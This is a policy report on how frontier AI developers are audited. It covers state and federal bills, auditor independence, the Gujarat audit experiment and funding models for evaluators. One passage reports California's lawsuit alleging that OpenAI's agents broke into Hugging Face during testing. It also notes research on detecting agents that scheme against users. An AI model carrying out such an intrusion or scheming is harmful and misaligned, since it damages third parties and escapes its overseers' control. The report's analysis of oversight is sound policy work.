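Private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would only have to supervise them. This arrangement works best when failures are frequent enough to count. The government could soon judge a regulator of delivery robots by the number of collisions, but a regulator responsible for preventing an AI catastrophe might do poor work for years without one occurring. The government would have to judge that regulator's methods directly, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

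A market with five frontier developers may also have too few customers to support many competing regulators, and a regulator that loses one client could lose a fifth of its business.

### California's two laws

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as something close to Hadfield and Clark's proposal, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records its successive versions. Initially, the state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organizations would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certification from any that fell below their requirements. A later version would have created a state commission to set standards. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have set minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for developers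 that did substantially better.

The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 has neither the certificates nor the commission. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs. The agency must consider their expertise, methods and conflicts of interest, and can suspend or end a designation. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee that doesn't depend on the result.

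No developer has to use an IVO, and the law creates no liability merely for failing to meet one of the agency's standards. IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at any particular company. California has thus kept the licensing step of a regulatory market without requiring developers to buy the licensed services. The designation may still help a customer or a judge decide which assessors to take seriously.

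AB 1405, which the governor signed the same day, regulates a wider group. From January 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California must register first, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines such an audit as a check on the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checks whether OpenAI is following its SB 53 framework would probably have to register, but one who only tests whether a model can write malware might not.

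Registered auditors must avoid interests and relationships that would impair their independence. They cannot seek or accept a job with a company they are auditing, but legislators dropped an earlier 12-month ban on joining it after the audit. Members of the public can report misconduct, and an auditor that breaks the rules may lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general. The audit report goes to the company, which does not have to publish it.

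Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported the two bills as complementary. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405. Its representative said that a registry without objective standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust, according to a Citizen Portal summary of a legislative hearing. She had a point, since a registration number might make an auditor look better qualified than it is. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by having the agency identify standards, but only for auditors that want to become IVOs.

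### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would use both designs. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It would require large frontier developers to hire an annual auditor on terms much like those in Illinois. "Very large" developers, which must also have more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would have to retain a licensed IVO as well.

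The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough, which no auditor in Illinois has to do. The bill defines good enough as "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a demanding and strange question for a safety inspector, who would have to estimate how much good a model will do, probably with the developer's help. A very useful model could pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree by a factor of ten about either the benefits or the risk.

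A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs after finding them independent of the AI industry and approving their methods. An IVO could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had verified turned out to fall short. It could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and that the developer had ignored its advice, which would give it a strong reason to write down its doubts.

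The bill would set several terms that METR has had to negotiate. The IVO would have access to records, staff and systems, and would have to report any significant limits on that access. It would report at least every six months, and whenever it learned something that invalidated an earlier conclusion. The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for softer wording before the government saw it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check the IVO's findings.

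Supporters like the bill's flexibility. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising proposal so far for managing frontier risks because it licenses assessors instead of fixing technical standards in law. Fathom, a group that sponsored SB 813, wants IVOs to compete and improve their methods. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they are independent, which suggests less confidence that a healthy market will develop.

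### Safety or immunity

Verification takes a developer time and exposes it to criticism, so legislators have considered offering something in return. Under the original SB 813, if a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff produced evidence to overcome that presumption. The law firm Pillsbury called this a powerful defence against civil liability.

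The argument for this bargain is that a voluntary scheme needs a reward. A developer might accept strict outside standards if doing so made its legal risks more predictable, and the public would gain more from that than from an optional scheme that nobody joined. The objection is that a developer could choose the least demanding certifier, pay for a certificate and then use it against people its model had harmed. Those people would struggle to rebut the presumption, because the developer would hold most of the evidence about how it built and tested the model.

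The final SB 813 removes the presumption. An audit that meets an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A favourable audit might help a developer persuade a jury that it was careful, but a critical one might help the plaintiff. Audits are voluntary, so a developer that expects criticism may not commission one. Illinois avoids that problem by making the audit compulsory, and it offers the developer no protection in a lawsuit over harm.

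Signatories to the EU code get a smaller benefit. Following the code gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

The FRONTIER Act would shield a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and even then the IVO would be immune if it had followed the bill's requirements and the Under Secretary's rules. Because the exception covers only death and serious injury, a business that suffered $2 billion of property damage could recover nothing from the IVO. Without some protection, few organisations could afford to assess a product that might cause losses far greater than their own assets. But with this much protection, a careless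 IVO would risk little beyond losing its licence.

The bill would leave the developer open to lawsuits under ordinary state law but would override state laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can pre-empt state AI laws, which means displacing them with a federal law on the same subject. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law.

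Obernolte and Trahan's earlier House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, appeared in June. It also relied on licensed IVOs, but pre-emption divided Republicans. Chip Roy, a conservative congressman from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The FRONTIER Act keeps pre-emption of state law but limits it to catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party assessment and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the pre-emption clause. States could still protect children, set rules for the AI their own governments buy, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. SB 813 and AB 1405 might also survive, because they regulate auditors without requiring developers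 to hire them.

State attorneys general could sue under the federal law if they opted in, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put theirs on hold. States would keep a role in enforcement but could no longer write stricter rules, such as the audit requirement Illinois added to California's legislative model.

The bill's timing could also leave a gap in enforcement. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, but the bill as introduced does not delay pre-emption, so California might have to stop enforcing SB 53 before the federal duty that replaces it began. Illinois has planned more carefully for a federal law. SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a designated federal law, provided that law requires audits at least as strict as the state's.

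On 23 July the House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending.

### What has followed a bad finding

A finding matters more if someone can use it to impose consequences on the developer. A regulator might issue an order or a fine, a government or victim might sue, an insurer might refuse to cover the developer, or a public agency might buy from another company.

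The EU has the largest fines, at up to 3% of a provider's revenue. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, a thousand times Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. These powers are a few months old, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a withdrawal under them. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

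Illinois's audit requirement does not begin until 2028, so nobody can violate it yet. California's attorney general has not yet won a penalty under SB 53.

The most important lawsuit so far followed an attack rather than an audit. California's November case against OpenAI rests on the company's conduct before and after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws. If a court accepts that reasoning, an earlier warning from an outside assessor would be powerful evidence in a similar case, because it would show what the developer knew.

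California's attorney general sued within two months of opening his investigation, despite the state's financial interest in the industry. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and says the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Relying on two companies for much of its growth might make a state slow to punish either.

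Other governments have sued OpenAI over its products. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states had already accused it of harming children and giving dangerous medical advice through ChatGPT. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that the company failed to report violent activity by a user who later carried out a school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). These suits could change what OpenAI offers the public, but they have less to do with how it develops its most capable models.

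The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Reuters reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed the industry-wide inquiry. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and can sue a company for deceiving customers, for example by advertising a clean assessment while hiding a critical one. It has not yet announced any charges from the inquiry.

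The effects of an assessment on insurance and public contracts are still mostly hypothetical. Insurers have become wary of AI for reasons unrelated to assessments. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. An insurer might learn from an audit like Illinois's whether a developer is well organised, but not how likely a large claim is or how large it might be. An IVO's report would be more useful to an insurer if enough of it were left unredacted.

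A public agency could refuse to buy from a developer with a bad report or no report. SB 813 does not require an assessment before a company develops or deploys a model in California, but it does not seem to prevent state agencies from asking for one before they sign a contract. No frontier developer is publicly known to have lost insurance or a government contract because of an outside assessor's finding.

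### Whether an outsider could delay a release

Under current law, the auditor in Illinois could not delay a release. The audit is annual and need not coincide with a new model, and the developer may publish its own safety report on the day the model comes out. From January 2027, a developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before deploying a frontier model in the state, but this requirement does not depend on whether the model is safe. In California, Bonta is asking a court to change OpenAI's practices, and a broad enough order might affect a release.

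The FRONTIER Act would give someone outside the company a direct way to stop a model release. Suppose the Act has become law and a very large developer plans to release a model on 1 June. In early May, the developer's IVO discovers that a user can remove the model's safeguards in an afternoon and get biological weapons help that is not publicly available.

1. On 10 May the IVO determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It has to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce by 13 May.
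2. The Secretary consults the Under Secretary and gives the developer a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too urgent for that, the Secretary could act without notice.
3. The developer offers a new filter, but the Secretary is not satisfied. On 20 May the Secretary serves a provisional order forbidding the release, which takes effect at once.
4. The developer has ten days to request a hearing and does so on 30 May. The Secretary must decide the case by 29 June and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
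5. The Secretary upholds the order, makes a written finding and issues a final order on 1 July, three days before the provisional one would have expired.
6. The final order lasts until 29 September. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding on each occasion, but must lift it if the danger passes.

The release would be almost four months late. Breaking the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and executives who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could challenge the provisional order in court before the final one was issued only on constitutional grounds. It could then ask the federal district court in Washington to set the final order aside as arbitrary or unlawful.

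The IVO can start this process but cannot block a release on its own. The bill says the Secretary "may" issue an order, so a Secretary who disagreed with the IVO, or whose president wanted the model released, could choose not to issue one. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised orders, but if the Secretary declined to act, no other federal agency could restrict the model on that ground.

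A less serious finding would have much weaker consequences. If the IVO thought the safeguards inadequate but the danger not imminent, it would recommend changes, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it intended to do. The developer could reply that it would do nothing. The IVO would then give its opinion that this was inadequate, the developer would pass the opinion to the Under Secretary, and the model could still be released on 1 June. The bill penalises a developer for failing to reply or for misrepresenting its plans, but not for rejecting the advice, unless the Under Secretary's regulations make some corrective action compulsory.

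The bill would also require a developer to follow its own published framework. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could ask a court to enforce that duty. If the developer had promised in its framework not to release a model with inadequate safeguards, the court might order it to keep that promise.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers submit their most powerful models to a government testing programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A shortage of testers would therefore delay the model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the oversight would be delayed if there were too few IVOs.

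## Who should choose and pay the auditor

Under both Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. This auditee-pays model is normal in other industries, including accounting and food safety. It has some merit, because the company that creates a risk bears the cost of checking it and can pick an auditor that knows the technology and can be trusted with its secrets. But the auditor depends on the company it is judging, and there is good evidence from other industries that this makes auditors lenient.

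### Why auditors go easy on their clients

An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to avoid writing a report that causes the client trouble. The client can encourage leniency without threats or bribes by replacing a strict auditor, because other auditors will notice. Auditors with a reputation for leniency then win more work, so the market as a whole can become lenient even if no individual auditor changes its behaviour.

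An auditor's conflict of interest is worse when it also sells other services to the client. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, mostly consulting. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025).

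Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. One study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites this as a sign that biased reporting is a real concern.

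An auditor may also hope to work for the client one day. AI developers can pay far more than a nonprofit evaluator, and California's new registration law will not require auditors to wait before joining a company they have audited. Koivula and Tlaie note that a developer's former employees who become auditors may still hold shares in it that they cannot yet sell, so a critical report could cost them money.

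Auditors can be biased without being dishonest. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, hiring people of good character will not remove the bias.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether changing how auditors are paid makes them more honest comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there that are likely to cause serious pollution have had to send the state's regulator an annual audit. Each plant hires its own auditor, whose team visits for about a day in each of three seasons to measure air and water pollution.

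On paper the system had strong safeguards. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

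Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative in 2009 and 2010. They randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. The 240 control plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
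3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at some control plants without telling the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. The auditors had put 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75–100% of the permitted level, while 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

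Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some still did so. Auditors in this system reported readings just below the particle limit at 39% of plants, but only 14% of the repeat readings fell there. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. This suggests that the new incentives changed auditors' behavior, and that the result was not due only to recruiting better auditors.

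The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the drop. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

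The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when its pollution was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

A parallel trial suggests that checking more often is not enough to reduce pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an earlier report on the project, describes how retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled government inspections at some plants, from two a year to four. The regulator cited those plants for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attribute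 this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They think each depended on the others. Auditors might have taken a higher fee without doing more work if nobody had checked their readings, and checks alone would have left plants free to hire lenient auditors. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate effect, since reported pollution rose sharply when it began. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who repeated the readings might have begun to collude with the auditors.

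### From hundreds of factories to a few developers

A frontier developer differs from a textile plant in ways that affect each part of the Gujarat reform. Random assignment is the easiest part to adapt, because most of its benefit comes from taking the choice of auditor away from the developer, which a regulator could do even with few auditors available. If only three organisations could competently audit a developer's claims about biological weapons, the developer could guess fairly well which one it would get, but it could not reward a lenient auditor with another contract or punish a strict one by hiring someone else.

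But annual reassignment would be wasteful because an auditor needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has to invest a lot in understanding a client. Three-year terms would give auditors that time, but with only three auditors in rotation, the first would return to the same developer in the tenth year. Each auditor would therefore have some reason to stay on good terms with every developer. Its staff might also hope to work for one.

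Repeat readings are harder to adapt to AI audits. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. A second AI auditor could rerun some of the tests or reread a sample of the developer's records, but no instrument can show whether a catastrophic risk is "very low". Linking pay to agreement between auditors might make them more careful about facts, but on questions of judgement it would reward them for guessing each other's answers.

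The choice of auditor is also limited by how few people are qualified. In the Gujarat study, more auditors applied than the researchers needed, from a pool of several dozen firms. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of frontier AI, many of them for governments. A rule that excluded everyone with a past tie to a developer might leave nobody to do the audits.

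Having few auditors could also help, because each would have more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets can give auditors better incentives, even when clients hire them directly, but they add that recent American history shows this isn't enough without a regulator. A few firms dominated each of the US accounting and credit rating industries, and that did not prevent the Enron scandal or the bad ratings before 2008.

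Even if auditors were paid centrally, a developer could still pressure them by restricting access. Plants in Gujarat had to let auditors in and could be closed for failing to submit an audit. METR takes no fee, but it still needs a developer's permission to see that developer's next model. A pooled fund would therefore make auditors much more independent if the law also required developers to admit them. Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator was willing to shut off a plant's electricity, and they might change much less if the official receiving them could impose only a $1 million fine.

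### Where the money could come from

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the developer pay the auditor, including payment by insurers, by regulators or through an industry-wide charge. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on which would work best. The options differ in who chooses the auditor and who could punish the auditor by withdrawing funding.

| Source of money | Who would choose the auditor | Who could withdraw the money |
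|---|---|---|
| Developer, with safeguards | Developer | Developer, when the contract ends |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Contributors |
| Statutory levy | A regulator, or a body it supervises | Legislature or regulator |
| Government budget | Government agency | Legislature |
| Insurers | Insurer | Insurer |
| Philanthropy | Evaluator and developer, by agreement | Donors |

The smallest change would be to let developers keep paying auditors directly, but with safeguards. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that evaluators and researchers published in September, calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with a developer and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly, would probably fail the first condition. The letter also calls for funding that would continue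 after an unfavorable report, which a contract with the developer can hardly guarantee after it ends. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving to or from a job at a developer.

These measures are worth having, but Gujarat's control group had safeguards too. A ban on contingent fees, like the one in Illinois's law, stops a developer from paying extra for a favorable report but not from hiring a different auditor the next year. Price competition may also weaken audits. When Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in 2028, a developer that wants only to satisfy the law will have a reason to look for the cheapest audit, and an auditor can cut its price by testing less.

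Anthropic seems to accept much of this argument. According to CNBC (2026), it described its payment to Accenture as a response to urgent need and said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor's independence also depends on whether it would lose business after an unfavourable report.

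Philanthropy lets an evaluator survive without the developers' money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. That is plenty for a small organisation, but donors can change their minds, and they have their own views about AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people worried about AI. A donor who believes that AI is extremely dangerous might prefer an evaluator that agrees. That bias would be the opposite of a paying client's, but the public would still have reason to discount the evaluator's report.

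Paying auditors from a government budget avoids both problems. When Brundage and colleagues made their estimate, the UK's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart had far less. But a government may want a model for its own use, or may want its country's companies to beat foreign competitors, and it can cut the budget of an agency that obstructs those goals.

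Insurers have an unusually good reason to want an accurate audit, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie describe a precedent from Germany, where a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV organisations that now inspect cars and much else.

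Boilers fail often enough for an insurer to learn from experience, and a single failure does limited damage. The damage from an AI catastrophe might far exceed the limit of any policy. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses no more from a $20 billion disaster than from a $500 million one, so it has little reason to pay for an audit that distinguishes between them. Koivula and Tlaie want clear liability laws, which would at least give developers a reason to buy insurance and accept the insurer's auditor.

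Businesses that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, could also pay for audits, much as investors pay some rating agencies. But each business would prefer that another pay, since it could usually benefit from the same report.

### How the United States supervises financial auditors

After Enron, Congress let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services audit firms could sell to their audit clients and created a body to supervise the firms. Congress rejected a proposal to make companies change auditors periodically, although it had the support of three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator.

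The supervisor is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) lists the PCAOB's four main tasks as registering audit firms, setting standards, inspecting the firms, and investigating and disciplining them. A firm that audits a listed company badly could therefore lose its registration as well as anger the client. The inspections serve a similar purpose to the repeat readings in Gujarat.

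Every year the PCAOB sets an "accounting support fee" and divides it among listed companies and securities brokers. They have to pay it, so the PCAOB doesn't depend on donations or on the audit firms' goodwill. According to *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026), the fee for 2026 is $306.0 million, of which listed companies owe $280.3 million and brokers the rest. The fee pays only for supervision, and each company still pays for its own audit.

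A company can't escape the PCAOB's fee by complaining about an inspection, but the SEC must approve both the fee and the PCAOB's budget. For 2026 it approved a budget of $362.1 million, down 9.4% from the year before, and cut the fee by 18.4%. Thomson Reuters reported that the PCAOB expected to have 817 staff at the end of the year, down from 864. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) quotes a statement by Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, who said that the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers" and called the SEC's oversight a crucial check on the PCAOB's authority.

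Atkins has a point, because a private body that can discipline firms and collect compulsory fees should answer to someone. But that accountability also means a levy protects a supervisor better from companies than from politicians. An administration that wanted weaker audits could appoint sympathetic commissioners and have them approve smaller budgets, without changing the law.

### An auditor of auditors for AI

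Brundage and colleagues propose a PCAOB-style nonprofit for AI, which they call an "auditor of auditors". The nonprofit could hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards. The FRONTIER Act would give a similar job to a federal official.

Supervision can be especially thorough in a market with so few audits. The PCAOB has to choose which of thousands of audits to inspect, but an AI equivalent could examine the files of every frontier audit each year. It could ask why an auditor had accepted a developer's explanation for a failed test, and whether the auditor had demanded the records. Inspectors would be hard to find, because most people who could judge an audit of a frontier developer already work for an auditor or a developer.

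The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would be simpler than having two bodies, and evaluators would know where to go for money. But a body that had selected and paid an evaluator might be reluctant to admit that the evaluator's work was poor, so someone else should probably check the results.

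Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set rules for incident reports and decide which auditors are qualified, among other tasks, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026).

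*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. FINRA, however, is supervised by the SEC. Without an equivalent supervisor, the three developers would help decide who was qualified to audit them. An auditor that had been strict with one of them might worry about losing its accreditation as well as its contract. The planners have not decided who will belong to the body or whether it will run tests itself, so this could still change.

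### A fund worth 0.05% of AI investment

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would select the assessors and pay them for the audits. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $1 for every $2,000. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund.

They calculated the cost from capital spending of $19–100 billion per company, which gives contributions of about $10–50 million each. They say this is roughly what large listed American companies pay for a financial audit. Capital spending has since grown, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, an average of more than $180 billion each.

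| Spending that counts | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|
| $19 billion (low end of the 2025 range) | $9.5 million |
| $100 billion (high end of the 2025 range) | $50 million |
| All capital spending by the four companies in 2026 | $360–370 million |
| Half of it | $180–185 million |
| A tenth of it | $36–37 million |

The full amount would almost exactly match the PCAOB's budget for 2026. But only part of this spending is on general-purpose AI, and nobody outside the companies knows how much. A company would have a reason to classify a data centre as ordinary cloud computing if that reduced its contribution. The fund would need either an agreed formula or an accountant to check the figures.

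A charge on capital spending would also sometimes fall on the wrong companies. Anthropic rents much of its computing, so it might contribute little while Amazon is charged for chips that Anthropic uses. Charging companies for rental spending too would fix this, but the fund would then charge twice for the same chips unless the owner could deduct those it leased to another contributor.

Even the smallest of the 2026 amounts would pay for audits of five developers and leave at least $11 million to check the auditors' work and train new ones. The audits would cost $25 million a year, at $5 million per developer, which fits Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the most demanding audits. At the full rate, the fund would probably have more money than a field of a few hundred specialists could spend well at first. A lower rate might be enough, or the fund could start with training.

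### Who runs the fund, and what happens when a contributor leaves

Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. They suggest this would also reduce the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money. The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve methods, rotate assessors between companies, and provide a protected channel for reporting interference.

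If the contributing companies appointed the nonprofit's board, no single company could choose its own auditor, but together they could still choose lenient auditors, because all of them would benefit if audits were generally mild, even if each might like to see a rival audited harshly. A better board might have a minority of industry members for their technical knowledge, with a regulator or several unconnected institutions appointing the rest. Fixed terms would make it harder to remove a member over one unwelcome report.

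A voluntary fund also has to survive the loss of a contributor. Suppose it collects $365 million from four companies, one of which pays $100 million. An assessor finds serious faults in that company's security, and the company leaves to arrange its own audits. The fund loses more than a quarter of its income. The other companies could make up the difference, but they would be paying more while a competitor escaped scrutiny, so they might leave too. Knowing this, the board might hesitate to send a strict assessor to its largest contributor.

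Contracts could reduce the danger. Companies could commit for five years at a time and pay a year in advance, and the fund could keep enough in reserve to finish every audit it had started. A company that wanted to leave might have to give two years' public notice and accept a final audit. These terms would make leaving slower and more embarrassing, but a company could still refuse to renew, and another developer could decline to join.

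Only a law could make every developer pay. New York's "required share" is already compulsory for large developers, but the state doesn't require the audits that such a charge could fund. Illinois does require audits, and it would come close to the Gujarat design if developers paid into a fund instead of buying their own audits and the state's emergency management agency assigned the auditors. Developers would probably object that the agency knew too little about AI to choose well. A short list of accredited auditors would help, provided the developers had not drawn it up.

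## Who funds independent research now

Illinois's audits will check whether developers keep their promises. To do that well, auditors will need tests for dangerous abilities, ways to detect deception, and measurements of how quickly models are improving. Outside researchers develop much of this, and no law requires anyone to fund them. They rely on money from philanthropists, governments and the developers.

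Manifund, a donation platform, maintains the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list that estimates how much the main funders give to AI safety, the field concerned with preventing severe harm from AI systems. Schmidt Sciences is also among the largest funders and matters mostly to universities.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna |
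| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | More than a dozen donors; nothing from major AI companies or their employees |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
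| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife, Wendy |

Adding up the rows would give a misleading total because some funders give to one another and many figures are estimates. The list also leaves out foundations that focus mainly on AI's effect on work, education and democracy, as well as most government research budgets.

### Money from developers

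Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropic partners, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with a little over $10 million. In its most recent round, the fund gave over $5 million to 11 recipients chosen from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The recipients included Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty, all of which now evaluate models for OpenAI or Anthropic. The grants paid for particular projects, such as Apollo's work on detecting agents that scheme against their users, but the field is small enough that some of the organisations that evaluate developers' models also receive research grants from developers.

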